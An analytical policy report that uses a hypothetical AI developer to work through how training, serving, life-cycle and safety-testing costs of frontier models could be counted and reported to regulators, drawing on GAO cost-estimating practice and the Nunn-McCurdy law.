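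Acquisitions need a separate rule. Suppose Calder buys a small developer for $300 million and finishes the model that the company was training. The price also covers engineers, customers and perhaps expected growth, so it is a poor measure of what the training cost. The seller's records of chip-hours and payroll would be a better measure, and the buyer should have to obtain them as part of the deal. Otherwise a large developer could leave part of a training run out of its report by buying the company that did that part.

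### Shared models, updates and partners

Calder's previous base model cost $314 million before fine-tuning. Suppose Calder built three products on it and spent $80 million fine-tuning them: $40 million on the first and $20 million on each of the others. If each product's report included the full cost of the base model, the reported costs would total $1,022 million, although Calder spent only $394 million. If the whole base cost were assigned to the first product, that product would appear to cost $354 million and the others $20 million each. Splitting the base cost equally would give totals of about $145 million, $125 million and $125 million, each more than Calder would have saved by cancelling that product.

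The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would cost a lot and add little information. This is reasonable for a safety report, but a cost report limited in the same way would leave out spending on the other variants. The developer should therefore report the base model once in a cost report and list the products under it.

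Updates make it hard to say when a model is finished. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates make it harder to tell a new model from a modified one, and that continuous training may leave no distinct "training run" to report. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run, including work after release, as part of the same model's life cycle. If Calder spent $10 million a month on updates, this approach would add $120 million to the model's cost over a year, whereas if Calder could call each month's update a new model, it would report twelve models at $10 million each. The Commission's approach is clearly better, though it means that a model's cost is never final while the developer keeps improving it. Each report therefore needs a closing date, and the next report should show what the developer has spent since then.

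Partners mostly affect the cost of serving customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, and the two developers have recorded this differently, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic counts all the revenue as its own and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's products and didn't pay for the compute behind them. Epoch AI thinks this difference may change its estimates of the companies' compute by 10–25%.

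If partners ran a fifth of Calder's service at their own expense, Calder's spending on serving customers would fall from $1,000 million to $800 million, though just as many people would be using the model. Its research spending wouldn't change but would appear to be a larger share of the company's total. A good reason to leave partners' chips out is that a developer may not be able to move them to research. But an overseer who wants to know how widely a model is used would want to include them. It seems best to show partners' compute on a separate line and note who paid for it.

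### When inference is research

Many proposals divide compute into training and inference, assuming that training builds models and inference serves customers. AI agents undermine this division because an agent that designs an experiment, writes the code and interprets the results uses inference at every step. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic's share-offering document lists four uses of its compute: research, model development, customers and internal use. An agent that helps to build the next Claude could plausibly fall under any of these except customers.

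The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". If an agent runs an experiment, draws the conclusion and rewrites the training code, perhaps no human has learned anything. Read literally, the exclusion then doesn't apply, and the agent's work counts under the general rule if it contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission may not have had this case in mind in July 2025, but two developers could now run the same experiment and count its computation differently, depending on whether a person or an agent read the results.

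A better rule would classify compute by the purpose of the task. If an agent runs an experiment, both the agent's compute and the experiment's compute count as research. If it helps the finance department with expense claims, its compute counts as overhead. Calder would have to label each job when it starts, since nobody could reconstruct the purpose of millions of jobs at the end of the year. Some labels would be wrong, and an agent can switch tasks partway through a job, so the rule should probably allow a developer to estimate the split from a sample.

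Serving customers can also contribute to research, because a developer may train its next model on customers' conversations. Calder would have served those customers anyway, so the $1,000 million should stay out of the research programme, which should include only the extra cost of collecting and preparing the conversations.

### Three counts of the same model

The next table applies the published rules to Calder's previous model, again in millions of dollars. The Forum and the Commission count operations, so their figures show how much Calder spent on the operations each includes.

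| Item | Cost | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 134 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 80 | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Abandoned runs | 60 | No | No | Yes |
| Running the teacher | 30 | Not addressed | Yes | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 90 | Not addressed | No | Yes |
| Experiments | 700 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **1,094** | **214** | **up to 244** | **1,094** |

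The Commission's total is an upper limit because some of the fine-tuning compute may have gone to training reward models, which grade another model's answers during training, and the guidelines exclude that compute. Epoch AI considers leaving it out a mistake, since the quality of the grading largely determines what the other model learns. Casper and colleagues' total would also fall if Calder could show that some of the work only reduced risks. None of the three totals includes the $350 million for research staff.

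The broad count makes a wasteful developer look as though it had built a more powerful model, and it requires Calder to decide which of its experiments belonged to the project. The narrow counts are easier to produce, and companies in different countries can apply them in much the same way. The Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The Commission allows an error of 30%, partly because developers must make the estimate before training begins. A 30% error on Calder's $244 million would be $73 million, more than it spent on both abandoned runs.

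Erben and colleagues suggest a middle course in which developers count all computation that directly changes a released model's weights, except for specific exclusions listed in the rules. They warn that each definition gives developers a reason to choose methods that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. A list of exclusions is therefore likely to need frequent revision. The Commission acknowledges that its own list may change with the technology. Its guidelines aren't binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

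### Choosing what each report covers

A legislature could ask for a report on each run, each model, each model family or the whole company. A model family here means a base model, the products built on it and the research that led to them. Calder worked on only one family during this period, so its entire research programme belongs to that family.

| Unit | Calder's figure | Easiest way to game it | Burden | Most useful for |
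|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | $134 million | Move work into fine-tuning or a teacher | Low | Noticing a large run and checking its size |
| Model | $394 million | Charge shared costs to another model | Moderate | Comparing one release with the next |
| Model family | $1,444 million | Assign experiments to the next family | High if families overlap | Seeing what a new generation costs |
| Company | $2,444 million | Move work to partners or affiliates | Low for the total | Tracking overall growth and matching the accounts |

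A report on a single run is easy to check against chip records, and officials could receive it before the run ends. It is also the type of report in which a developer can most easily understate the cost. If Calder ended pre-training early and called the remaining training fine-tuning, the reported cost would fall and the model might be just as good.

Reporting by model gives the figure most people want when they ask what a model cost, but it requires a ruling on almost every item discussed above. Reporting by family avoids dividing a base model's cost among its products and includes the experiments, but a developer working on two generations at once has to decide which one each experiment was for. Calder could assign $100 million of experiment costs to its next family without changing what its researchers did.

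A company can't lower its reported total by moving a cost from one line to another, because the total has to agree with its accounts. This may be one reason several laws and bills now use company-wide figures to decide whom they cover, although the total reveals little about risk.

Calder could avoid most of the arguments by reporting at several levels and not dividing every cost among models. It would report $2,444 million for the company, including $1,444 million for research and development. Of that, it would attribute $394 million to the model, with the cost and chip-hours of the final run given separately, and report the remaining $1,050 million as shared research. Nobody would need a formula for dividing the shared research among models, and an overseer could still ask questions if the amount suddenly doubled. The main drawback is that a developer could put too much in the shared line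 to make each model look cheap. A regulator could respond by requiring developers to assign any experiment above a certain size, for example $10 million, to a model or a named research project.

### A rocket with the same problem

Public programmes have boundary problems too, even though a legislature pays for them and its auditors can examine the books. GAO reported in 2014 that NASA's preliminary cost estimate for the Space Launch System, the large rocket it developed for crewed Moon missions, covered only the first version up to its first test flight. The estimate left out the second flight and the larger versions that NASA already planned to build. Congress could see roughly what it would cost to reach the first launch but not to keep using the rocket.

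In 2019 GAO found that NASA had moved about $0.8 billion of planned costs from the first mission to later ones without lowering the original budget against which it measured overruns. NASA calculated that development costs had grown by about 15%. When GAO took the moved costs out of the original budget, the growth was 29%. In 2023 GAO reported that senior NASA officials considered the rocket unaffordable at its current cost, and that the agency still didn't plan to measure production costs to monitor affordability.

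Calder could do the same thing by accident. Suppose it had told a regulator that its research programme would cost $1,300 million, and then moved experiments budgeted at $100 million to the next model family. It would report spending of $1,344 million, an overrun of 3%. But only $1,200 million of the original budget was for the remaining work, so the true overrun was 12%. A reporting rule should therefore require a developer that moves work across the boundary to move the matching part of the budget with it, and to restate earlier figures on the new basis.

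## Estimating cost over a model's whole life

Calder spent $394 million on its previous model before releasing it. That figure excludes the cost of running, monitoring and updating the model for as long as customers used it. A life-cycle cost estimate covers costs both before and after release. US agencies prepare such estimates for weapons, ships and large computer systems, and laws passed by Congress require the defence department to explain itself when a weapon's cost rises past set limits. The estimating method suits AI models fairly well, but the cost limits would need more changes.

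### What the estimate covers

A life-cycle estimate covers a programme's costs from first concept to disposal, and GAO includes money the agency has already spent. That spending shouldn't affect a decision about whether to continue, since nobody can get the money back, but Congress needs to know the amount to judge what the whole programme costs. The defence department's reporting template for weapons already in service therefore has separate columns for sunk costs and costs still to come.

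Agencies also make quicker and narrower estimates. A budget estimate usually covers only the next few years, like Calder's plan to spend $15 billion on compute next year. One person can produce a rough order-of-magnitude estimate in a few hours, and GAO warns agencies never to treat one as budget-quality. Most outsiders' estimates of training costs are closer to these rough estimates.

Spacecraft cost a lot to develop because nobody can bring them back for repairs, but aircraft, ships and computer systems typically cost far more to operate than to develop and buy. The costs of a model with many customers probably follow the second pattern, so an overseer who asks only about development may miss most of them.

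### Twelve steps and four tests

Federal auditors judge agencies' cost estimates against GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). The guide divides cost estimating into twelve steps, and GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* matches those steps with eighteen best practices. An estimate that follows all of them should be comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible.

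| Step | Best practices | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Include all life-cycle costs | Comprehensive |
| 2. Plan the work | None | None |
| 3. Define the programme | Describe it completely, realistically and on its current schedule | Comprehensive |
| 4. Choose a structure | Divide the programme by product, with nothing missing or counted twice | Comprehensive |
| 5. Set ground rules and assumptions | Document all that affect cost | Comprehensive |
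| 6. Obtain data | Use records from comparable programmes; adjust for inflation | Accurate |
| 7. Develop a single best estimate | Use the best method for each part; make few mistakes | Accurate |
| | Cross-check the large items; obtain an independent estimate | Credible |
| 8. Test sensitivity | Show how the total changes with the main assumptions | Credible |
| 9. Analyse risk | Put numbers on the uncertainty | Credible |
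| 10. Document the estimate | Record data and methods; let a stranger repeat the work; match the programme's description | Well documented |
| 11. Present it to management | Keep evidence that managers reviewed and accepted it | Well documented |
| 12. Update it | Keep it current with changes and actual costs; explain differences from the plan | Accurate |

Estimators don't have to work in this order, and they often repeat steps 3 to 7 as they learn more.

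Calder's $394 million figure would fail the first test because it leaves out operating costs, just as NASA's early estimate for its Moon rocket left out the cost of later flights. An analyst unfamiliar with the programme must be able to recreate a well-documented estimate. For a training run, the analyst would need at least the number of chip-hours, the price per chip-hour and the reasons for choosing that price.

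Nobody can know at the start whether a forecast will come true, so auditors judge an estimate's accuracy by checking whether the estimators used suitable data, did the arithmetic correctly and kept the figures up to date. Rents for one common chip rose 38% in five months, so a general price index would be nearly useless for adjusting Calder's largest cost for inflation.

A credible estimate comes with evidence of how wrong it might be. The estimators change one assumption at a time, calculate a range of possible costs and compare their result with one from an independent team. An estimate that passes all four tests can still be badly wrong, but a reader will at least be able to find out why.

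GAO wants the estimate to be a "living document" in which actual costs gradually replace forecasts. On large projects, agencies do this with earned value management, which compares the planned cost of the work completed so far with what that work actually cost. Suppose Calder planned a 90-day training run at $134 million. After 45 days it has spent $70 million but processed only 40% of the training data:

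Value of the work done = 40% × $134 million = $53.6 million

Cost efficiency = $53.6 million ÷ $70 million = 0.77

Forecast final cost = $134 million ÷ 0.77 = about $175 million

An overseer would learn about the $41 million overrun halfway through the run. The method works because progress through the data is easy to measure. It would be much harder to apply to Calder's $700 million of experiments, because nobody can measure how close a search for new ideas is to completion.

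### How an estimate becomes oversight

The defence department has the most elaborate system. Its Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE) prepares or approves independent estimates for the largest weapons programmes. According to CAPE's *DoD Cost Estimating Guide* (2025), about 1,500 government analysts across the department estimate costs for 160 major weapons and information systems and many smaller programmes.

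*Cost Estimation/Affordability*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, explains that an official can't approve a major programme's move to its next phase without considering an independent cost estimate. The Defense Department also budgets for the independent figure unless the official specifically approves another. Contractors on major programmes must report their costs on contracts above $50 million, which gives analysts a record for later estimates. AI has no comparable record, so an independent team estimating the cost of Calder's next model would have to rely mostly on Calder's own data.

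Programme managers are also supposed to set a "should cost" target below the independent estimate, because they can otherwise use a generous estimate as an excuse to spend the full amount. Padded budgets from AI developers would carry the same risk.

Once officials approve an estimate, it becomes the baseline against which they measure later costs. Managers of major programmes report unit costs every quarter, and Congress receives regular Selected Acquisition Reports. A law from 1982, known as Nunn-McCurdy after its sponsors, sets limits on how far the unit cost can grow:

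Acquisition unit cost = (research and development + procurement + related construction and other acquisition costs) ÷ number of units

| Breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% |

The percentages come from the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* and apply to cost growth after adjusting for inflation. Without the second column, a department could approve a new baseline each time costs rose and never report a large increase.

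After either kind of breach, the department must notify Congress, within 45 days of the quarterly report's closing date or of a special report. A critical breach has a much more serious consequence. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must end the programme unless the Secretary certifies to Congress, within 60 days of the date when the cost report is due, that

- the programme is essential to national security;
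- no acceptable alternative costs less;
- CAPE considers the new cost estimate reasonable;
- the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control the cost.

If the programme continues, the department has to restructure it to address the cause of the cost growth. The department also withdraws the most recent approval, and the programme generally can't sign new contracts until it gets another approval.

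Sentinel, a nuclear missile that will replace the 50-year-old Minuteman III, had a critical breach in January 2024. The department withdrew its approval to proceed with development and began to restructure the programme. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reported that the missile was expected to cost at least $141 billion and that its first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. The Air Force and its contractor still hadn't settled the software design, but GAO saw the breach as a chance to correct mistakes in the programme's design and requirements. The law didn't prevent the overrun, but it made officials look for its causes and justify the programme again.

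Overruns remain common among weapons programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reported GAO's finding that costs had risen at 46 of 72 major programmes, by $122 billion in total, and fallen at 16, by $47 billion. Estimates and limits don't guarantee cost control. This might matter less to a legislature overseeing private developers, since knowing what they are doing is more important to it than saving their shareholders money.

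The cost-growth law was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Unit Cost Reports*, but Congress has changed some related rules. In December 2024 it told the department to apply the same growth thresholds to highly sensitive classified programmes and send the reports to the armed services and appropriations committees. This is a useful precedent for AI because it lets legislators receive cost reports without the reports being published. In a smaller change, the critical-breach rule no longer requires the Secretary to consult a military council on the programme's requirements, according to the current text in Counsel Stack's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*.

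In December 2025, Congress also reduced the number of systems that count as "major" by raising the spending thresholds. According to McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA*, the threshold for research and development rose from $115 million to $275 million, and the one for total spending from $540 million to $1.3 billion. These thresholds are separate from the Nunn-McCurdy percentages. Many contractors below the new thresholds will no longer have to use earned value management. By contrast, a Senate committee's bill for 2027 would require contractors to notify the department when a price rises more than 25% above their bid or the previous year's price (Obis, 2026, *Senate lawmakers bring back acquisition reforms dropped from final 2026 NDAA*).

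### Dividing a model into parts

A work breakdown structure for a model could begin with the phases that cost estimators already use for AI software. *Cost Estimation Guidance for AI Software Development Projects* (Minkiewicz, 2025) lists planning, data preparation, choosing an algorithm, training and tuning, deployment, and maintenance and monitoring. This list suits a manager, but an overseer would want testing and security listed separately, because a developer could otherwise cut either one without much changing the larger total that includes it. The list also has no line for retiring the model.

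The structure below adds those lines. Suppose Calder fills it in on the day it releases the model, when it has already spent the $394 million and expects to operate the model for two years. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Line | What it includes | Spent by release | Two years of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training and running the teacher model | 120 | 0 |
| Training | Final run, abandoned runs, fine-tuning | 274 | 0 |
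| Testing | Tests of abilities, safeguards and reliability | In shared research | 40 |
| Security | Protecting the model's weights from theft | In shared research | 50 |
| Serving | Chips, electricity and support for customers | 0 | 900 |
| Monitoring | Looking for misuse and failures | 0 | 100 |
| Updates | New data and further training | 0 | 240 |
| Retirement | Moving customers to a successor, storing the weights | 0 | 10 |
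| **Total** | | **394** | **1,340** |

The table shows that the $394 million omits the cost of testing and protecting the model before release. Calder paid for that work from the $1,050 million of shared research that it doesn't divide among models. An auditor would ask Calder to separate those costs next time. GAO's definition starts at the first concept, so the shared research should also appear beside this table, on its own line.

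Each line should include every cost of the work it describes, whether for chips, staff or outside firms. If the testing line covered only the testing department's salaries, the computing bill for the same tests would be hidden in another line. Calder also needs a rule for work that could fit on two lines. Here, testing an update counts as testing, and the update line covers only making it.

### A range for Calder's model

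The table gives a life-cycle cost of $1,734 million, of which development is only 23%. Most of the rest depends on how much customers use the model. Developers measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Calder expects customers to use 1,000 trillion tokens over two years and expects serving and monitoring to cost $1 per million tokens:

Serving and monitoring = 1,000 trillion tokens × $1 per million = $1,000 million

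Calder has little evidence for the roughly $1,000 million it expects to spend running its new model. It assumes this cost will be about the same as what it spent serving customers with an older model while it was building the new one. The other $734 million in its lifetime estimate covers development, testing, security, updates and retirement.

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. For the first two assumptions, Calder thinks there is an 80% chance that the true value lies within the range. The others are plausible alternatives.

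| Assumption | Expected | Range | Life-cycle cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use over two years | 1,000 trillion tokens | 500–2,000 trillion | 1,234–2,734 |
| Serving and monitoring cost per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.67–$1.50 | 1,404–2,234 |
| Updates per month | $10 million | $5–20 million | 1,614–1,974 |
| Monitoring, as a share of serving cost | 11% | 5–20% | 1,679–1,814 |
| Life of the chips used in the final run | 4 years | 6–3 years | 1,693–1,775 |

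Demand moves the total most, by $1.5 billion from one end of its range to the other. Chip life made the largest difference to the cost of the final run, but it moves the life-cycle cost by only $82 million. (Calder's choice of chip life would matter more if it also served customers on chips it owned.)

Calder can't find the overall range by combining all the worst cases, because they are unlikely to happen together. Suppose use and cost per token are independent, and that each is as likely to be half its expected value as double it. Statisticians would then combine the two uncertainties through their logarithms:

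Combined factor = exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 2.23

Serving and monitoring therefore have about an 80% chance of costing between $450 million and $2.23 billion. Adding the other $734 million gives a range of about $1.2 billion to $3.0 billion for the whole life of the model, with a central estimate of $1.7 billion. The range leaves out uncertainty about updates and the smaller items, which would widen it slightly.

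Use and cost per token may not be independent. If serving became cheaper, Calder might cut its prices and attract more use, which would partly offset the savings. A sudden rise in demand could also force Calder to rent chips at short notice for a high price, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, and the upper end of the range would then be too low. An overseer should ask a developer how it treated this link, because a spreadsheet that ignores it can look more precise than it is.

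The two-year life is a ground rule that may be wrong. If a successor replaced the model after one year and the yearly costs stayed the same, the life-cycle cost would fall to $1,069 million. Over 80% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from model versions less than six months old, so a one-year life is plausible.

### Demand can look like an overrun

Suppose Calder updates the estimate six months after release. Customers have used 350 trillion tokens instead of the expected 250 trillion, and serving and monitoring have cost $0.90 per million tokens instead of $1, for a total of $315 million. If spending continues at that rate, the remaining 18 months will cost $945 million, and the life-cycle estimate rises to $1,994 million.

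The total has grown by 15%, although Calder is serving customers more cheaply than it planned. The whole-life cost per million tokens has fallen by 18%, from $1.73 to $1.42, because Calder is spreading its fixed costs over more use. If customers had used half as much as expected over the two years, the total would have fallen to $1,234 million, but the cost per million tokens would have risen by 42%. A regulator that applied the Nunn-McCurdy limits to this unit cost would then record a critical breach, even though the only change was that people preferred another company's model.

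Weapons programmes have a milder version of this problem, since cutting an order from 100 aircraft to 50 raises the development cost per aircraft. The law lets a programme keep its approval if, without the change in quantity, unit costs would have grown by no more than 5% over the current baseline or 10% over the original. An AI rule would need a similar adjustment almost every quarter. It would be simpler to set separate limits on the cost of development and the cost of serving a million tokens, and to have demand reported without limiting it.

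Nunn-McCurdy wouldn't cover most of a model's life, because its formula leaves out ordinary operating costs. The defence department examines those costs in sustainment reviews, which begin within five years of a weapon entering service and recur every five years. On that schedule, Calder might release and retire several models before the first review.

Rolling forecasts, which the developer revises at regular intervals, predict demand much better. After six months, Calder has usage data for one quarter of the model's expected working life and can use it to estimate the rest. If the cost of serving and monitoring over the remaining 18 months has an 80% chance of falling within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast, the life-cycle range narrows to $1.6–2.7 billion. The range is still wide, but an overseer can check whether it keeps shrinking and ask why if it doesn't.

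A forecast that changes every quarter can also hide an overrun, because the latest figure always looks close to the actual cost. Calder should therefore keep its first estimate on file and show how much of each change came from use, prices and new work.

### Changing plans, shared chips and old data

Developers often change what they are building partway through. Suppose Calder set out to make a chatbot and decided halfway through development that the model should also carry out long tasks alone. The model would need more fine-tuning and different tests, and it would use more tokens per customer, so the first estimate would no longer fit the product. Minkiewicz regards such changes as normal in AI work, which proceeds by experiment, and advises estimators to budget in phases and expect to revise their figures.

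The defence department already makes some allowance for this in software. Many of its software programmes have detailed requirements for only the next one to five years, so CAPE's guide classifies those without a longer schedule by their cost over five years. Their estimates must be updated every year. For a frontier model, five years is too long and yearly updates may be too infrequent. Calder could instead estimate the cost before the final run, again before release, and then every three months.

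The department still has to describe what it is buying. Maven, a military AI programme, started without well-defined requirements because officials wanted new abilities quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials said they then couldn't hold suppliers to the work they needed each week, and that they have since added performance measures to their contracts. It also reports that they studied their costs over time to prepare a comprehensive estimate, which includes the cost of keeping the system running.

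For that review, GAO interviewed officials at five federal agencies and examined 13 AI purchases. Army officials, who had warned that agencies underestimate infrastructure costs, said that buyers often count only the cost of training a model and that the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't suit AI. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how common these problems are. Buyers also know less about costs than developers do. But all five agencies had trouble understanding AI costs, so the problem probably isn't limited to a few inexperienced buyers.

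The problem of shared hardware is harder to solve, and forecasting more often does little to help. Each destroyer has its own engine, but Calder may use the same chip for three models in one day. Calder can charge each model for its chip-hours at a standard rate. But if it switched one model off after a year, it would still have to pay for the chips it had reserved, and their cost would move to other models. An estimate should therefore show how much of the future spending Calder can still avoid.

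Estimators also have trouble finding past projects to compare with a new model. GAO's sixth step is to collect records from comparable programmes, but Minkiewicz notes that similar AI projects are rare and that their data quickly become outdated. Formulas based on past projects have the same weakness. Calder's forecast of $1 per million tokens was based on an older model and was 10% too high after six months.

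Agencies are doing little to improve their records. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool for suicide prevention in 2023 because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Officials didn't write down what they had learned, even though the department had several similar projects. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined closely was systematically collecting such lessons, and all four agreed to start.

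Minkiewicz's guidance has limited evidence behind it. It draws mainly on published examples and experienced estimators' common sense, and Minkiewicz proposes collecting figures from real projects next. The advice to give a range instead of a single number still seems right, because a single number is more misleading when less is known about past costs.

Short development cycles let estimators find out quickly how wrong they were. Major weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver, so an estimator may retire before delivery. Calder can compare its forecast with actual use within months and apply what it learns to the next model. The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster Before the Next War Arrives?* quotes a June 2026 GAO report that found leading companies reassess their business plans regularly and invest more as a product shows progress. A developer that works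 this way probably already has rolling forecasts, and an overseer could ask for those before designing a new form.

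## Counting spending on safety testing and safety research

Calder tested and protected its previous model before releasing it, but its accounts include the cost of that work in $1,050 million of shared research without listing it separately. To report that cost separately, Calder would have to decide what counts as safety spending. The term can cover at least six kinds of work, each of which could reasonably go under another heading.

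### What the term can cover

The table shows what Calder spent on each kind of work while it was developing the model.

| Kind of work | What it includes | Calder's cost, $ million | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Checking whether the model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network | 14 | The same tests guide product decisions |
| Outside evaluators | Fees and free access for independent testers | 2 | Donors or governments often pay the testers |
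| Alignment research | Studying how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend | 26 | It can make models more useful |
| Safeguards and filters | Systems that block dangerous requests, and experiments on training models to refuse them | 18 | Customers would demand many of them anyway |
| **Narrow total** | | **60** | |
| Security | Protecting the model's weights from theft | 30 | It protects the company's property |
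| Monitoring in use | Looking for misuse and failures | 100 | It is a cost of serving customers |
| **Broad total** | | **190** | |

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so security reduces the risk to the public. But Calder would guard a model that cost $394 million even if it were harmless, as most companies do with valuable software.

The $100 million for monitoring covers an older model that Calder was selling at the time, and it is part of the $1,000 million Calder spent on serving customers. Monitoring grows with sales, so a company that counts it as safety spending can report an increase without doing any more research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists monitoring and research separately. In its example of a company's disclosure, classifiers that look for misuse take 4% of all compute, research that doesn't improve capabilities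 takes another 4%, and research that does takes 64%. That company could truthfully report a safety share of 4%, or 8% if it included the classifiers.

Outsiders can't fill in any of these lines from published accounts. Epoch AI divides the spending of three developers into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, and for Anthropic it can't separate staff costs from the rest.

### What testing costs

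Developers rarely publish what an evaluation costs, and the best public figure on outside testing is one evaluator's fundraising. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, announced $71 million of new funding commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. That is more than Calder's narrow total, but it isn't the cost of testing any particular model, because METR also does its own research and the commitments may cover several years.

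METR says it takes no money from AI developers, but they give it a lot of free use of their models. So most of the cost of its work never appears in a developer's accounts, and a developer could put almost any value on that use. Suppose testers use 100 billion tokens on Calder's model without paying. At Calder's serving cost of $1 per million tokens, it has given them $100,000 of compute. At a customer price of $10 per million, it could claim to have given $1 million. A reporting rule should require developers to value free use at serving cost.

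Inside the company, people can easily cost more than chips. Suppose Calder tests whether its model can break into computer networks, using 500 tasks and 20 attempts at each, and each attempt takes 2 million tokens:

Compute = 500 × 20 × 2 million tokens × $1 per million = $20,000

Security specialists spend 2,000 hours writing the tasks and checking the results. At $150 an hour, their work costs $300,000, 15 times as much as the compute. A regulator that collected only compute figures would miss most of what Calder spends on a test like this, and might conclude that testing costs almost nothing. Better tests need even more of the specialists' time. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to design evaluations with subject experts, check AI graders against human ones, and test long conversations as well as single questions.

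Delay can cost more than either. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. If Calder left the 50,000 chips from its final run idle for three weeks, the lost time would be worth $63 million at a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour. That is slightly more than Calder spent on all the work in the narrow total, but it would record the cost as ordinary training or idle capacity. Calder could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work. A developer should be able to report such a pause on a separate line, with dates and a reason, so that it gets credit for what may be its most expensive safety decision.

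### One sum and three percentages

Calder's $60 million is 15% of what it spent on the model, 4% of its research programme and 2.5% of the company's total.

| Calder's total | $ million | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 394 | 15% |
| Research programme | 1,444 | 4% |
| Company | 2,444 | 2.5% |

The 15% is the most flattering figure and the least sound, because Calder paid for the safety work out of shared research, which the $394 million excludes. Adding the $60 million to the cost of the model lowers the share to 13%. A regulator can prevent this mismatch by requiring that everything in the safety figure also appear in the total. The share of the research programme is probably the most useful of the three, since it compares safety work with the work that creates new risks. The company share would fall if Calder signed up more customers, even if its researchers' work stayed the same.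 With security and monitoring included, the company share would be 7.8%.

Journalists can also accidentally misstate the total on which a safety percentage is based. In September 2026, Anthropic published two safety shares, one for all its AI research compute and one for research led by AI. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". But Anthropic's figures were shares of research compute, and its safety category included much more than monitoring.

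### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's estimate is the best public figure on how a frontier developer divides its compute between safety and other research. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate covers one week, 13–20 July 2026, and counts work such as alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as safety research. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety used about 6% of research compute overall and about 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI.

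These two figures limit how much of that week's research compute AI-led research could have used, a share Anthropic didn't publish. If AI-led research is part of the overall total, its share can't have been much more than half. At exactly half, its safety work would account for the whole 6%, and the rest of the company's research would include no safety work.

The 6% is equivalent to about 4% of all Anthropic's compute, since at least 66% of its compute spending went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the week was typical of the third quarter, when Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute, safety research received roughly $0.4 billion of it. This estimate is crude, partly because some internal use isn't research.

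A single week may not be representative, because the work comes in bursts. Suppose Calder normally does research on 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for safety, a share of 5%. When it adds 50,000 chips for a final training run, the share falls to 3.3%, although safety researchers still have the same 5,000 chips. A company that could choose its own week would choose one between large runs or just before a release, when testing peaks. Once the company had labelled its jobs, producing figures for every week of the quarter would take little extra work.

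Labelling work as safety or capability involves judgement. When work advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, so it considers its safety figures conservative. Dean and Larsen are stricter, counting anything with a positive effect on capability as capability work. Suppose $12 million of Calder's $26 million of alignment research made models no more capable, $8 million made them slightly more capable, and $6 million helped safety and capability equally. Anthropic's rule would lower Calder's narrow total from $60 million to $54 million, and Dean and Larsen's would lower it to $46 million. These reductions are modest for Calder but would be large for a company whose safety work was mostly teaching models to behave well for customers.

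Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also calls compute an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some of the research depends more on people, and acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such figures. The 6% figure is therefore more useful as a baseline for tracking Anthropic over time than for comparing it with Google or OpenAI. Even the trend will mean little if Anthropic changes its labels without recalculating the earlier figures.

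### Pledges and minimum shares

Several people have proposed much higher shares than Anthropic's. OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023, when it promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years.

The words "to date" made the pledge much smaller than it sounded. Suppose Calder had made the same promise when its $2 billion cluster was the only compute it had secured. It would owe $400 million of compute over four years, or $100 million a year. Its compute spending has since grown to $10 billion a year, so it could keep the promise by devoting 1% of that to safety.

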